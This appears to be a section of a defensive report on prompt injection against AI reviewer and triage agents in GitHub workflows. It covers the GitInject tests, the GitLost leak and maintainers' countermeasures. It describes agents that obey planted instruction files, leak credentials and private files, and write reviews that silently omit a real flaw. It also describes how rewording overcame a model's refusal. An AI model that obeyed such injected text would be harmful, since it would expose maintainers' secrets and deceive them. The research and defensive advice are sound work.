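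## Tests of AI reviewers in live repositories

Hackerbot-claw tried only four times to manipulate an AI agent. Isbarov and colleagues ran a much larger test with GitInject, a framework that attacks real AI workflows in temporary GitHub repositories. They published their first results in June 2026 and a revised version in November.

For each test, GitInject creates a public repository and adds the workflow, some source code and the credentials the workflow needs. It then opens an issue or pull request containing the attack, and GitHub runs the workflow as it would for any project. Afterwards, GitInject checks what happened, for example whether a credential appeared in a comment, and deletes the repository. The researchers owned every repository they attacked and paid for the model calls themselves.

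The researchers tried eleven attacks on five workflows: pull request reviewers built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's actions, Anthropic's triage example, and assistants from Google and Cline. Not every attack suited every workflow, so they tested 23 combinations, running each five times per model.

Each attack either succeeded in all five runs or failed in all five. The researchers calculated that an attack that failed all five times could still have a success rate as high as 43%, and an attacker can try again by opening another issue.

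### What worked against which agent

| Harm attempted | Claude | OpenAI's Codex | Gemini | Cline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stealing a credential | 1 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 1 |
| Making a review overlook a flaw | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | Not tested |
| Revealing private information | 0 of 1 | Not tested | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Running up the model bill | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

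Fifteen of the 23 combinations worked, and every provider was susceptible to at least one attack the researchers rate as high severity.

The table overstates how vulnerable some agents are with a recent model, because it counts a combination as successful if the attack worked with any tested model. Two of the five successful attacks on Codex worked only with GPT-4o mini, an old, small model. GPT-5.4 refused all four credential and review attacks that the researchers tried on it.

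In Cline's leak, which also involved GPT-4o mini, the agent listed the owner's private repositories in a public reply. It presumably needed a broader credential than the workflow token to do this, and many projects would not have given it one.

The attack that runs up the project's model bill worked in every test, but it is the mildest. It uses a very long pull request description to make the model do as much work as possible. With Claude Opus 4.7, one such pull request cost the project $1.11, or $0.32 if the model refused. A hundred would therefore cost between $32 and $111, which a volunteer paying for the model personally would notice. A spending limit on the API key caps the loss, but once the limit is reached, the reviewer stops working for everyone until it resets.

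### Instruction files from strangers

The most serious attacks used the file where many projects now keep instructions for their AI agents, such as how to run the tests and which coding style to follow. It is usually named `CLAUDE.md`, `AGENTS.md` or `GEMINI.md`. The agent loads this file before it looks at the contribution and treats it as coming from the project's owner.

A pull request can add or change any file, including the one that contains the owner's instructions to the agent. If the workflow downloads the contributor's version of the project and starts the agent there, the agent reads a stranger's instructions as if the owner had written them, even if nobody has accepted the contribution.

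Isbarov and colleagues compared this route with ordinary text in a pull request or issue. The table leaves out Cline and the attack on the model bill:

| Model | Attacks that worked through ordinary text | Attacks that worked through an instruction file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
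| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models refused everything that arrived as ordinary text, while seven of the nine obeyed both instruction files. The researchers also delivered identical instructions both ways, so better wording in the files doesn't explain the difference. For instance, all three Gemini models refused to reveal the Gemini model key when the request was in the pull request's description but complied when it was in the instruction file.

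In another test, a pull request contained a real security flaw. Claude reported the flaw when it reviewed the code without an added instruction file, but when the file was present, it wrote an otherwise normal review that did not mention the flaw. A maintainer would find the omission harder to notice than a leaked credential, because nothing unusual appears in the repository and the review looks competent.

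Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed all ten rewordings of each instruction file and refused all ten rewordings of the same requests in a pull request's description. The instruction files also worked on GitLab and Hugging Face, though the researchers tried only two attacks with one agent there. Some attacks in ordinary text also worked on Hugging Face, so the difference between instruction files and ordinary text may not hold on every platform.

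Encouragingly, the newest models tested from Anthropic and OpenAI resisted the instruction files. The newest from Google did not, and the researchers decline to call the results a trend because they tried only two attacks per model. Providers have since released newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected hackerbot-claw's replacement instruction files, either because it was better at this than Sonnet 4.5 or because the attacker's text was cruder than the researchers'.

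### Ordinary issues were harder to exploit

Attacks through issues mostly failed. In Anthropic's triage example, configured so that anyone could start it, all three Claude models refused both attacks. The Gemini models refused the same two attacks, and only Cline's assistant complied with one of them.

This result is better than the example's settings would suggest, but it covers only two attacks, and RyotaK and Microsoft both got Claude to reveal credentials in similar workflows by other means. A project that only triages issues is probably less exposed than one that reviews strangers' pull requests, because an issue can't introduce a new instruction file.

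### Which projects these results apply to

A maintainer usually has to loosen some default settings before a stranger can manipulate an AI reviewer through an instruction file, because under the defaults a stranger's pull request gets no AI review. GitInject deliberately covers projects that review outside contributions automatically, so its results describe what can happen after a maintainer has made that choice. Wang and colleagues' scan is a better guide to how common weak workflows are.

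The researchers themselves switched the trigger in Google's workflow to `pull_request_target`, so the Gemini results don't apply to the workflow as Google published it. Google documents this trigger as an option, with a security warning.

GitHub has since made that arrangement harder to set up. In June 2026, it released a version of its standard download step that blocks fetching a fork's code under `pull_request_target`, and it planned to extend the restriction to older supported versions in July (GitHub, 2026). A project that wants the arrangement now has to override both this restriction and GitHub's December block on the trigger. The restriction doesn't apply if the workflow pins an old version of the download step or fetches the code another way. It also doesn't cover workflows that start from a comment, which is how many maintainers ask an agent for a review.

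Anthropic has also fixed part of the problem. By late April 2026, ashwin-ant had merged a change that restores the main `CLAUDE.md` file from the project's own branch, as the action already did with some configuration files. The change did not cover instruction files in subfolders, which Claude also loads. An outside contributor pointed this out on 29 April and proposed a fix, but it is unclear whether Anthropic adopted it. The GitInject results for Claude probably come from a version of the action without the April change, or from a setup that the change didn't protect.

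Anthropic warns that its simpler component, `claude-code-base-action`, doesn't restore these files. A project using that component would still be exposed if its workflow downloads a stranger's branch.

### What simulated tests missed

Researchers often test prompt injection in simulators, which give the model imitation tools and record what it tries to do. This takes less work than creating a repository for every attempt. Isbarov and colleagues moved ten of their attack tasks into three well-known simulators, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, to test how well simulator results predict what happens on GitHub.

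The experiment combined the tasks with five models and two kinds of work, reviewing pull requests and fixing failed tests. Of the 100 resulting combinations, 69 could run in all three simulators and had a matching live result. On GitHub, 14 of the 69 attacks worked. The best simulator missed ten of those 14 (71%).

The simulators missed these attacks because a simulated machine is nearly empty. On a real machine, the download step may have left a token on the disk, other running programs hold keys, and the agent treats an instruction file as if its owner had given the instructions. An attack that looks for a credential in a simulator finds none, so it appears to fail even when the model has followed the attacker's instructions.

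Simulators can also make a workflow look more dangerous than it is. In two of the ten tasks, the attack worked in simulation but failed on GitHub, where the agent's sandbox hid the credential or blocked the connection that the attack needed.

The 71% is not a general error rate, because six of the ten tasks relied on features that the simulators don't have, so the researchers had largely built the misses into the comparison. The sample of 14 successful attacks is also small, which gives a statistical range of about 45% to 88%. Still, the result shows that a model's good score on a simulated benchmark is a poor reason to trust a particular workflow.

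The account used to test an attack can change the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers used to suggest attacks, proposed a way to make an automatic repair workflow attach a release label to unreviewed code. The attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account. From an outsider's account the workflow never started, because when a pull request comes from a fork, GitHub leaves out a detail that the workflow checks for. The researchers dropped the attack, which a simulator would have counted as a serious vulnerability.

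### What each defence stopped, and what it cost

The researchers then tested defences against the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests. They also gave the protected agents five ordinary review jobs, such as spotting a vulnerability or noticing outdated documentation:

| Defence | Attacks that still worked, of 9 | Ordinary jobs still done, of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Don't leave the workflow token on the machine's disk | 6 | 5 |
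| Limit the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
| Remove Markdown files before the agent starts | 3 | 4 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 0 | 4 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 | 4 |
| Token, tools and Markdown defences together | 2 | 4 |
| Those three, and only trusted authors | 0 | 3 |

Adding one line, `persist-credentials: false`, to the download step keeps the token off the disk. The change did not impair any of the five jobs, and the researchers recommend it for every repository, whether or not it uses an agent. It does not protect the model key or prevent manipulated reviews.

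Limiting the tools stopped every attempt to steal credentials, because the tested thefts relied on shell commands. It also caused one ordinary job that needed the shell to fail. This defence is probably weaker than the table suggests, because an attacker may find another tool to use, as Microsoft (2026) did with Claude Code's file-reading tool.

Limiting an agent's tools can't fix a manipulated review, because the agent only has to leave something out. Removing Markdown files stopped the attacks that put instructions in a file, but not those that put them in the pull request's description. It also prevents the agent from reviewing documentation. The researchers tested only Markdown, but Gemini CLI also loads commands from another type of file, and Anthropic's action supports custom tools written as code. A maintainer who lists the files to remove would have to check the list after every major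 update.

The filter for trusted authors blocked all nine attacks because they all came from people it excludes. It would not stop an instruction file that a maintainer had accidentally merged earlier. How much usefulness is lost by filtering also depends heavily on the project. A project that installed a reviewer mainly to handle strangers' pull requests would lose most of the benefit, even though the four-out-of-five result suggests a small loss.

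The advice-only setup had the worst result in the table, preventing none of the nine attacks, because an agent that can't merge can still leak a key or write a misleading review. But it did stop the agent from merging bad code on its own, which should matter more to a small project with thousands of users than preventing a wrong comment.

### What a volunteer could do in an hour

For a project that already has an AI reviewer, an hour is enough for most of this:

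1. Take away the agent's ability to merge, and set a spending limit on its model key.
2. Add the line that keeps the workflow token off the disk, then check that no later step needed the token to save changes.
3. Update the action, and make sure the agent starts in the project's own branch.
4. Remove the tools that a review doesn't need, beginning with the shell.

The third step handles instruction files more neatly than deleting Markdown. Anthropic recommends keeping the project's own version in the main folder and putting the contributor's files, if Claude needs them, in a separate subfolder. Claude can then read the proposed changes without starting from the contributor's copy. This arrangement is sensible, but the researchers did not test it, and other agents may handle subfolders differently.

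The fourth step is the most likely to take longer than planned, because finding out which tools a reviewer needs takes several trial runs. A list of allowed tools can also have no effect, as happened with Gemini CLI's outdated setting name. A maintainer can check that the list works by asking the agent, in a test pull request, to do something harmless that the list should forbid.

Maintainers can limit the AI reviewer to trusted authors in a few minutes, since GitHub now offers rules based on a person's role in the repository. It is harder to decide whether the project can do without automatic reviews for everyone else. It probably can if the reviewer was added mainly to save maintainers from reading their colleagues' routine changes.

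### Approving every run

GitHub can also hold an outsider's pull request until a maintainer approves the workflow run. Until then, the agent doesn't start, so it can't leak a key, write a misleading review or spend money. The researchers don't score this approval step in their table because it changes what the project is running. Once a maintainer approves the run, the agent is as exposed as before.

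The protection therefore depends on how carefully the maintainer reviews the changes before approving a run. GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* tells maintainers to inspect the proposed changes and to be especially alert to changes in workflow files. It doesn't mention instruction files for agents, so a maintainer could follow the advice carefully and still approve the attack that worked best in GitInject. Maintainers who use this option should also check those files.

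Maintainers who receive two outside pull requests a week would hardly notice the extra work, but those who receive fifty would be back to reading everything themselves, which they had hoped to avoid. Delay is also a problem because GitHub deletes runs that have waited more than 30 days.

The approval requirement applies only to pull requests from forks, so it can't delay an agent that answers new issues. GitHub lists it among the safeguards for `pull_request` but not for `pull_request_target`. A project that uses `pull_request_target`, the more powerful trigger, should test from an outside account whether its runs wait for approval.

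On 28 July 2026, GitHub began automatically holding runs it identifies as potentially malicious in public repositories until someone with write access approves them on the website (GitHub, 2026). This more selective form of approval needs no setup and spares maintainers from approving routine runs. But GitHub designed it against attackers who use stolen credentials to plant workflows, and there is no evidence that it recognises a hostile instruction file in an ordinary pull request.

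The hold also leaves the difficult decision to the maintainer. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) notes that repository owners must still decide who reviews a held run and what evidence they need before approving it. A company can give that job to its security team, but a sole maintainer who wanted less to read has to work out whether GitHub's warning is right.

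## GitHub Agentic Workflows and the GitLost report

Maintainers must themselves add most of the defences that Isbarov and colleagues tested, but GitHub Agentic Workflows, an open source tool, builds similar ones into the workflows it produces. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* that GitHub Next, the company's research group, developed the tool with two Microsoft teams. GitHub released a technical preview in February 2026. On 11 June, GitHub (2026) opened a public preview and listed issue triage among the tool's uses. General release followed on 28 October.

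The maintainer writes a text file in two parts. Settings at the top specify the trigger, the agent's permissions and the kinds of change the agent may request. The text below them describes the task in ordinary language, for example "read each new issue and suggest one label". A command-line program then compiles the file into a standard workflow that GitHub can run. The agent can be Copilot, Claude, Codex or Gemini.

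The compiler also pins actions and, in its default strict mode, rejects a file that gives the agent write permissions. It runs the scanners actionlint, zizmor and poutine only if the maintainer asks for them.

### The protections around the agent

According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the designers assumed that an agent would try to read and change things it shouldn't, so they set limits on its actions that don't depend on its judgement.

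The agent has read-only access. To post a comment or add a label, it writes a request, which a separate job with write permission carries out after the agent finishes. That job accepts only the kinds of change the maintainer has listed, up to a set number, such as three pull requests per run. GitHub calls these changes "safe outputs".

The agent also runs without the project's credentials. A separate program, a proxy, holds the model key and passes the agent's requests to the AI company. GitHub's *Security Architecture* warns that code already running beside the agent may be able to use this proxy. Someone who gained control of the agent could therefore spend the project's money during the run, but should not be able to steal the key and use it later.

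A firewall lets the agent connect only to approved internet addresses, so it can't simply send what it has read to a stranger's server.

The tool also checks the agent's input and output. Before the agent starts, the tool removes links to unapproved sites and converts HTML tags, including comments that GitHub hides from readers, into plain text. The agent still reads the words, so this doesn't prevent prompt injection. After the agent finishes, the tool blanks out any stored secrets it recognises, and a second AI agent looks for leaked credentials, malicious code and violations of the project's rules. If the second agent reports a problem, the tool blocks the changes by default.

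GitHub's *Safe Outputs* notes that safe outputs may publish text or merge pull requests automatically, and that human review depends on the settings. The name can therefore suggest more supervision than a project has. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) reports that the protections don't cover write permissions granted directly or jobs that a maintainer adds by hand.

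### The four questions for a triage task

Anthropic's triage example is a useful comparison, since it does the same job:

| Question | Anthropic's triage example | Agentic Workflows with default protections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can start it? | Anyone with a GitHub account | People who pass a check on their role |
| Whose text does it read? | Strangers' issues | In a public repository, text from owners, members and collaborators |
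| What may it change? | Issues, directly | Nothing directly; a later job makes the listed changes |
| Which secrets are within reach? | The model key and the workflow token are on the same machine | The tool keeps them outside the agent's container |

GitHub's filter for public repositories hides outsiders' content when the agent fetches it, which doesn't suit triage because triage involves reading strangers' issues. A maintainer can lower the filter, or let trusted reviewers label individual issues that the agent may read. Labelling keeps a human check on every issue, but someone has to read each one before the agent does.

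If a project opens triage to everyone, the answers to the first two questions are the same as for the older templates, but the answers to the other two are better. A manipulated agent could still request a wrong label or a misleading comment, but it couldn't rewrite old issues unless the maintainer had listed that change as allowed.

Workflows that review outside code have a stricter default. According to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, workflows for pull requests ignore any pull request from a fork unless the maintainer has listed that fork as accepted. This blocks the usual way for a stranger to submit an instruction file.

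According to GitHub, the agent's job also saves files to a cache, so the lesson from Cline about not using the cache in release workflows still applies.

### Price and availability

Since October, the tool has been available for every repository on github.com, including those on GitHub's free plan, but using the model costs money. GitHub charges in credits worth one cent each and by default stops a run at 1,000 credits, or $10, which is a lot for sorting one issue. If a stranger opened a hundred issues and each triggered a run that reached the limit, the bill would be $1,000, so a volunteer should probably set a much lower limit.

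Many of the October additions are aimed at companies, such as support for a company's own machines. Others could help smaller projects that keep private work on GitHub. Rojas cites coverage of new enclaves, isolated areas designed to prevent leaks when a workflow covers several repositories. A leak of that kind was in the news in July.

### What Noma did

Sasi Levi of Noma Security published the test in *GitLost* on 6 July 2026, during the public preview. The workflow started when somebody assigned an issue. It gave the issue's title and body to an agent that could post a public comment and read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones.

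Levi wrote an issue that looked like a routine message from a sales executive and included a request for a file in a private repository. The agent fetched the file and posted its contents in a public comment.

The private file was a README only a couple of lines long, from a test repository. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that the agent also posted a README from a public repository and that a third repository in the test had none. Nothing of value leaked, but the same request could have worked for a more sensitive file the agent could read.

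The model refused at first. Levi tried several variations and found that adding one connecting word made the agent treat the request as part of its existing task. Levi doesn't give the number of attempts, so the safeguard's failure rate is unknown.

Accounts differ on which model the agent used. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) names GitHub Copilot, while the workflow file reproduced in mcp.directory's *GitLost* names Claude Opus 4.6. The file is better evidence of which model was used in the published run, though Noma may have tried both.

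Anyone with a GitHub account could open the issue, but the agent started only after someone else assigned it. Levi says an automation assigned the issue, but according to mcp.directory, the researchers did so themselves. In either case, checking who started the run would not have kept the outsider's text from the agent. RyotaK had already found this limitation in Anthropic's permission check. Levi says the attack also worked with other triggers.

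Noma used its own repositories, and none of the published accounts describes a real victim.

### How the comment got past the protections

Several protections worked as designed. The agent changed nothing in the private repository and produced one comment, which the maintainer's settings allowed. The firewall did not prevent the leak because the text left through GitHub itself.

The check on the agent's output probably had little evidence of a problem. It looks mainly for credentials and malicious code, and a README is neither. The checking agent also sees only the proposed changes and the material around them, not the repositories, so it may have had no information showing that the text was private. According to mcp.directory, the settings limited which repositories the agent could read and which kinds of change it could request, but nothing compared the comment's text with the private files.

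It is less clear why GitHub's filter for outsiders' content didn't hide the issue. The issue may have come from an account the repository trusted, or the filter may have been set low. Or the workflow may have put the issue's text directly into the prompt, where a filter on what the agent fetches would not apply. In March, GitHub was still promising controls based on an author's role and on whether a repository was public, so the version Levi tested may not have had the current default.

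### A product failure or a permissive set-up

Noma calls GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product. Several developers who commented on the test blamed the configuration instead, and the workflow file supports their view. Its declared permissions covered only the repository it was in. An ordinary workflow token can't read another private repository, so the agent must have had a separate credential with wider access, which somebody had to create and supply. GitHub already advised maintainers in its documentation to give access to as few repositories as possible.

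Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* similarly argues that the agent never exceeded its authority. On this view, GitHub could not prevent the leak, just as it could not stop someone from giving a password to a program that exchanges messages with strangers.

The case against GitHub is that it promoted the tool by pointing to its layered safeguards, but these didn't stop a leak that one extra word made possible. GitHub also knows which repositories are private, so it could have blocked a public comment, or held it for review, whenever the agent had read a private repository during the same run.

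Access to several repositories was not a strange thing to test either. In GitHub's June announcement, an executive at the car retailer Carvana praises the tool for handling "changes that span multiple repositories". mcp.directory accepts much of the developers' criticism but adds that a researcher demonstrating this kind of weakness has to create the conditions for it. The number of organisations with a similar set-up is unknown.

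The configuration is the better explanation of the leak. With only the ordinary workflow token, the agent could not have leaked the private file, however the issue was worded. But the criticism of the safeguards matters for organisations whose agents need to read several repositories, because they can't remove the risk by returning to the default configuration.

The two sides disagree less about the remedy. In SC Media's *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows*, Levi says the danger comes from giving an agent access to private repositories while it reads text from a public one. Levi favours credentials with limited access, isolation and staged review over trying to filter out injected instructions. Noma sells products for securing AI agents, but a maintainer can follow this advice without buying one.

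This attack pattern was already known in May 2025, when Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* described how Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner had used a public issue to make an AI agent reveal private information through GitHub's MCP server, which gives language models access to GitHub. Agentic Workflows uses the same server but can run with nobody watching, whereas the earlier case involved a person's own agent.

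### GitHub's response

Noma told GitHub about the problem before publishing and proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing credentials between repositories. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, GitHub had not added the note or answered The Register's questions when the story appeared.

Forkast and Kiteworks write that GitHub did update its documentation. The accounts are compatible if the update came after the first reports, as Kiteworks suggests. Forkast also reports that GitHub issued no CVE number, security advisory or public statement, which is consistent with GitHub regarding the problem as a configuration mistake. Without a CVE number, a maintainer who relies on vulnerability alerts would not have received an alert about the problem.

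GitHub has also removed a reason to create broad credentials. According to DevOps.com's *GitHub Agentic Workflows*, the tool can now run with the built-in workflow token instead of requiring a personal access token. A project that joined the preview early may still have its personal access token stored as a secret. Its maintainer should check what that token can read and delete it if nothing else uses it.

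### Which projects have something to lose

This leak can't happen to a volunteer who maintains one public package and has no private repositories. In that project, a manipulated agent is more likely to post something misleading, request an unwanted change or waste money.

Research groups are more exposed because a laboratory may publish one package while keeping unpublished analyses, a paper under review or a student's thesis in private repositories under the same organisation. Some community projects prepare security fixes privately, and a leak would reveal the flaw before users could update. Even a sole maintainer may have private repositories under a personal account, and a token that covers "all repositories" would include them.

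InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) quotes technology executive Vijendra Malhotra, who advises organisations to treat everything in the private repositories their agent can read as "one well-crafted issue away from public." This advice is reasonable for an agent that responds to strangers, but too pessimistic for one that reads only text written by maintainers.

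These groups can avoid the problem by giving the public triage agent no credential beyond the workflow token. If an agent needs private material, it can run in a private repository and report there. If one agent has to triage public issues and use private material, the maintainer can require a person to approve each comment before the tool posts it. A small group may find this review acceptable for a few issues a week.

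The run's records need the same care as its comments. The tool saves prompts, outputs and logs for later inspection, and people outside the project can often download them from a public repository. The tool redacts stored secrets from these files, but it would not redact a paragraph from an unpublished paper.

### Copying the new samples

GitHub encourages people to copy workflows for this product, as it did with the older ones. In its June announcement, it directs maintainers to ready-made examples, including some for triage, in a public repository called `agentics`. GitHub (2026) also listed the ability to "remix workflows between repositories" in slides for an April presentation. The retailer Marks & Spencer has built a catalogue of workflows for its teams to reuse, according to an executive quoted in the announcement.

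So copying is intended, and at least one large company already does it internally. GitHub has not disclosed adoption figures, so it is not known how common copying is among volunteers.

GitHub's samples grant narrower permissions than many older templates. A sample in its security guidance lets the agent read code and workflow runs, and request only new issues and comments. Someone who copies that sample and uses the ordinary workflow token gets a fairly cautious setup.

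But the file doesn't show everything the agent can read. Noma's test workflow also had read-only permissions and a single permitted output, so a maintainer reviewing it would have found little to object to. The wider access came from a credential stored outside the file. Two projects can therefore run identical workflows but give their agents very different access, so a maintainer has to check the repository's and organisation's stored credentials as well as the workflow file.

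## How a fix reaches projects that copied a template

GitHub corrected its summary template in February 2026, but that did nothing for the 93 workflows that Wang and colleagues later found with the old version. A publisher who discovers a mistake can correct the template, the action that the template calls or, if the publisher is GitHub, the rules that apply to every repository. Each kind of correction reaches different projects:

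| Place of the correction | Who gets it without doing anything | Who misses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The template | People who copy it afterwards | Everyone who has already copied it |
| The action | Projects that follow its moving version label | Projects that pinned an older version |
| GitHub's defaults | Every repository that the new default covers | Repositories that GitHub exempts or whose owners opt out |

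A change inside an action can spread very quickly. GitHub's June 2026 restriction on fetching a fork's code spread this way because it was part of `actions/checkout`, the standard download step. The newsletter Main Branch wrote that the new default had "already applied itself to your workflows whether you read the changelog or not."

But an action's developers can change only what happens inside the action. In GitHub's summary template, the unsafe line was in a script inside the copied file, and it ran after the model had returned its answer. No update to `ai-inference` could have repaired that line, and the same is true of most of the weaknesses in Wang and colleagues' scan.

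Publishers could avoid some of this by giving people less to copy. GitHub lets one workflow call another in a different repository, so a template could consist of a trigger, some permissions and one line that calls the publisher's workflow. The publisher could then correct the steps for everyone who follows the moving label. Maintainers would lose some of the control that leads them to copy files, and they would have to trust the publisher to keep attackers out of its account.

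### What Dependabot can update

Dependabot can keep the actions in a workflow current if the maintainer turns this on. It reads the version after the `@` in each line that calls an action, looks for a newer release and opens a pull request to update the version. It doesn't change the permissions, the prompt, the action's settings or the project's own scripts.

A copied workflow has no version of its own and no record of which template it came from or when, so Dependabot has nothing to compare it with. A maintainer can merge every Dependabot update for two years and still have the unsafe script they originally copied.

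Updating the action but not the file that uses it can cause new problems, as it did when Gemini CLI stopped reading an older setting name. A version update would not have corrected the name in that file.

A maintainer can partly make up for this by adding a comment at the top of the file with the template's address and the date it was copied. Comparing the two versions once or twice a year then takes a few minutes. The work is dull, though, and the comparison is harder to read if the project has changed its copy heavily.

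### The conflict over pinning

In March 2025, attackers took over `tj-actions/changed-files`, an action that about 23,000 repositories used to list the files changed in a pull request. They moved its version labels to malicious code that exposed secrets. *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* (Houwing, 2026) traces the attack to another action, `reviewdog/action-setup`, whose compromise most likely exposed the access token of the tj-actions bot. Projects that had pinned tj-actions to an earlier commit, an exact saved state of its code, did not run the altered version.

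*Re-Enabled GitHub Actions Expose Thousands of Repositories to Mini Shai-Hulud*, Zanki's 2026 report for Socket, describes how two compromised actions that had been offline became available again in September 2026 with their malicious labels still in place. The labels led to Mini Shai-Hulud, malicious software that steals credentials from workflows. GitHub's dependency graph lists about 15,000 repositories that depend on one of the actions, issues-helper. That figure counts the projects that could have run the code, whether or not they lost a secret.

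While the action was offline, a workflow that called it would presumably have failed, and a busy volunteer could have left the failure for later. When the action came back, the workflow could have started working again and run the malicious version, even if the maintainer had done nothing wrong that month.

Pinning protects against both kinds of incident, but it also blocks fixes. A project that pinned Anthropic's action to a version before v1.0.94 kept the flaws that RyotaK had reported, while projects on the moving label received the fixes automatically. AI companies' actions needed repeated security fixes in 2026, so an old pin on one of them becomes risky sooner than an old pin on a step that installs Python.

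Pinning is also harder to do properly than it looks:

- A precise version number such as v1.2.3 is usually still a label that an attacker can move, as happened with Trivy. Houwing notes that since 2021 only the full identifier of a commit has fixed an action to code that cannot change.
- In 2023, the security company Chainguard showed that GitHub could accept a commit from somebody's fork as if it belonged to the original action. A maintainer who copies an identifier from an untrusted page could therefore pin the attacker's code.
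- A pinned action may call other actions that its developers have not pinned, or download the newest version of a program each time it runs.

GitHub plans to solve at least part of the last problem. The security company GitGuardian describes a new section in workflow files that would lock both the actions a project calls and the actions those call in turn. GitHub would check them against the recorded commits before a job starts. This would make pinning more complete, but somebody would still have to approve each update.

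The usual compromise is to pin by full commit identifier and let Dependabot propose newer versions. This works if the maintainer merges security updates promptly but waits a few days before merging routine ones, because other people often discover a hijacked release within hours. Merging every update automatically as soon as it appears loses most of the protection.

If a maintainer knows that the pull requests will pile up unread, I think the vendor's moving label is probably safer for the AI action. None of the hijacked actions described here belonged to an AI company, but known flaws in AI companies' actions were common. Pinning makes more sense for a small action maintained by one stranger, because it rarely needs urgent fixes and its owner's account may be easier to steal. Pinning every action is worth the upkeep in a workflow that holds a publishing token, because a hijack there could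 reach the project's users.

### Bounties without advisories

Projects that pinned an action need to be told to move to a newer version, and those that copied a template need to be told to edit their copy. Security advisories are the normal way to tell them. *Comment and Control* (Guan et al., April 2026) covers three vendors that paid bounties for weaknesses in their AI agents but reportedly issued no advisories.

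A vendor that pays a bounty acknowledges the problem to the researcher who found it, but users of the product learn nothing from the payment unless the researcher publishes a report and they happen to read it. If the vendor has fixed the action, projects that use a moving label may not need to know about the problem. A project that pinned an older version would have no reason to change the pin unless it heard about the problem.

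A vendor can have defensible reasons for not issuing an advisory. A catalogue entry normally names the affected versions and the fixed one. This works for a coding error but poorly for prompt injection, which Wiz points out has no complete remedy, so the vendor has no fixed version to name. An entry can also do harm by misleading readers, as nnU-Net's did.

These arguments support a different kind of notice rather than no notice. A short statement that names the unsafe setting and the safe replacement would help owners of copied workflows more than a version number would. Vendors' practice also varied. Google published its Gemini CLI advisory that same month, while Anthropic had fixed its permission check in January without mentioning a vulnerability.

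Even a good advisory may not reach every affected project. GitHub's alerts for vulnerable actions have relied on version numbers, so they may miss projects that followed the stricter advice and pinned an action by commit identifier, even though those projects most need the warning.

### How GitHub's defaults changed

GitHub can change settings for people who read neither advisories nor changelogs. For years it mostly avoided doing so for existing projects:

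| Date | Change | Effect on existing repositories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | A setting that stops workflows from approving pull requests | None unless the owner turned it on |
| February 2023 | A read-only workflow token by default | None unless the owner turned it on |
| December 2025 | `pull_request_target` always uses the workflow file on the main branch | Automatic |
| June 2026 | `actions/checkout` refuses a fork's code under `pull_request_target` | Automatic for projects that receive the new version, with an opt-out |
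| December 2026 | A block on `pull_request_target` in public repositories | Automatic unless the owner has allowed the trigger |

The 2023 exemption matters to research groups and volunteers with old projects. If a repository dates from 2019 and its owner never changed the setting, a workflow without a `permissions` block can still receive a token with write access to almost everything. In a new repository, the same workflow would get a read-only token. Someone who copies a workflow from a recent project into an old one may therefore give the workflow far more access without changing a line.

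Houwing explains that GitHub kept the permissive option in 2022 to avoid breaking existing workflows. The concern was reasonable given GitHub's scale, for which Houwing cites a figure of 71 million jobs a day. A change that broke one job in ten thousand would stop about 7,000 a day, and many would belong to people with no time to find out why.

Waiting also did serious harm. GitHub Security Lab described the danger of running a fork's code under `pull_request_target` in 2021, a year after GitHub introduced the trigger, but GitHub scheduled its default block for five years after that warning. GitHub (2026) cited the attacks on tj-actions, Trivy's action and the build tool Nx as reasons for its March security roadmap, which promised safer defaults and more central control.

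Until December 2025, GitHub took the privileged workflow from whichever branch a pull request targeted. Projects often keep several branches, such as one for each older release they still support. According to Socket, vulnerable versions therefore kept running from other branches after maintainers had corrected the main one. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) announced that from 8 December the workflow file would always come from the main branch, so correcting it there became enough. GitHub also changed how it evaluates the branch rules that protect stored deployment secrets.

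In the June change, GitHub tried to stop the dangerous combination without removing the trigger. The download step now rejects requests for the fork's repository, the pull request's branch and the exact commits behind it, among others (The Hacker News, 2026). GitHub kept an opt-out for projects that need one, such as those whose coverage report requires access to a private package registry. It named the opt-out `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout` so that reviewers and scanners would notice it.

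Since 2021, GitHub has required approval for workflow runs from first-time contributors, but The Hacker News notes that `pull_request_target` runs start without manual approval. The rule therefore did not protect the workflows where an attack could do the most damage. In July 2026, GitHub added an automatic hold on suspicious runs, which partly closes this gap.

Houwing wrote in October 2026 that many of the newer protections were still opt-in for existing organisations. Most of the automatic changes apply to pull requests, not issues.

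### Which scanners read workflow files

GitHub can also warn maintainers about a weakness without changing their projects. CodeQL, its rule-based code scanner, checks workflow files. In April 2025, GitHub made these checks generally available and turned them on automatically for repositories that use the scanner's default setup (GitHub, 2025). The owner of a copied workflow could then get a warning without knowing that the file needed checking.

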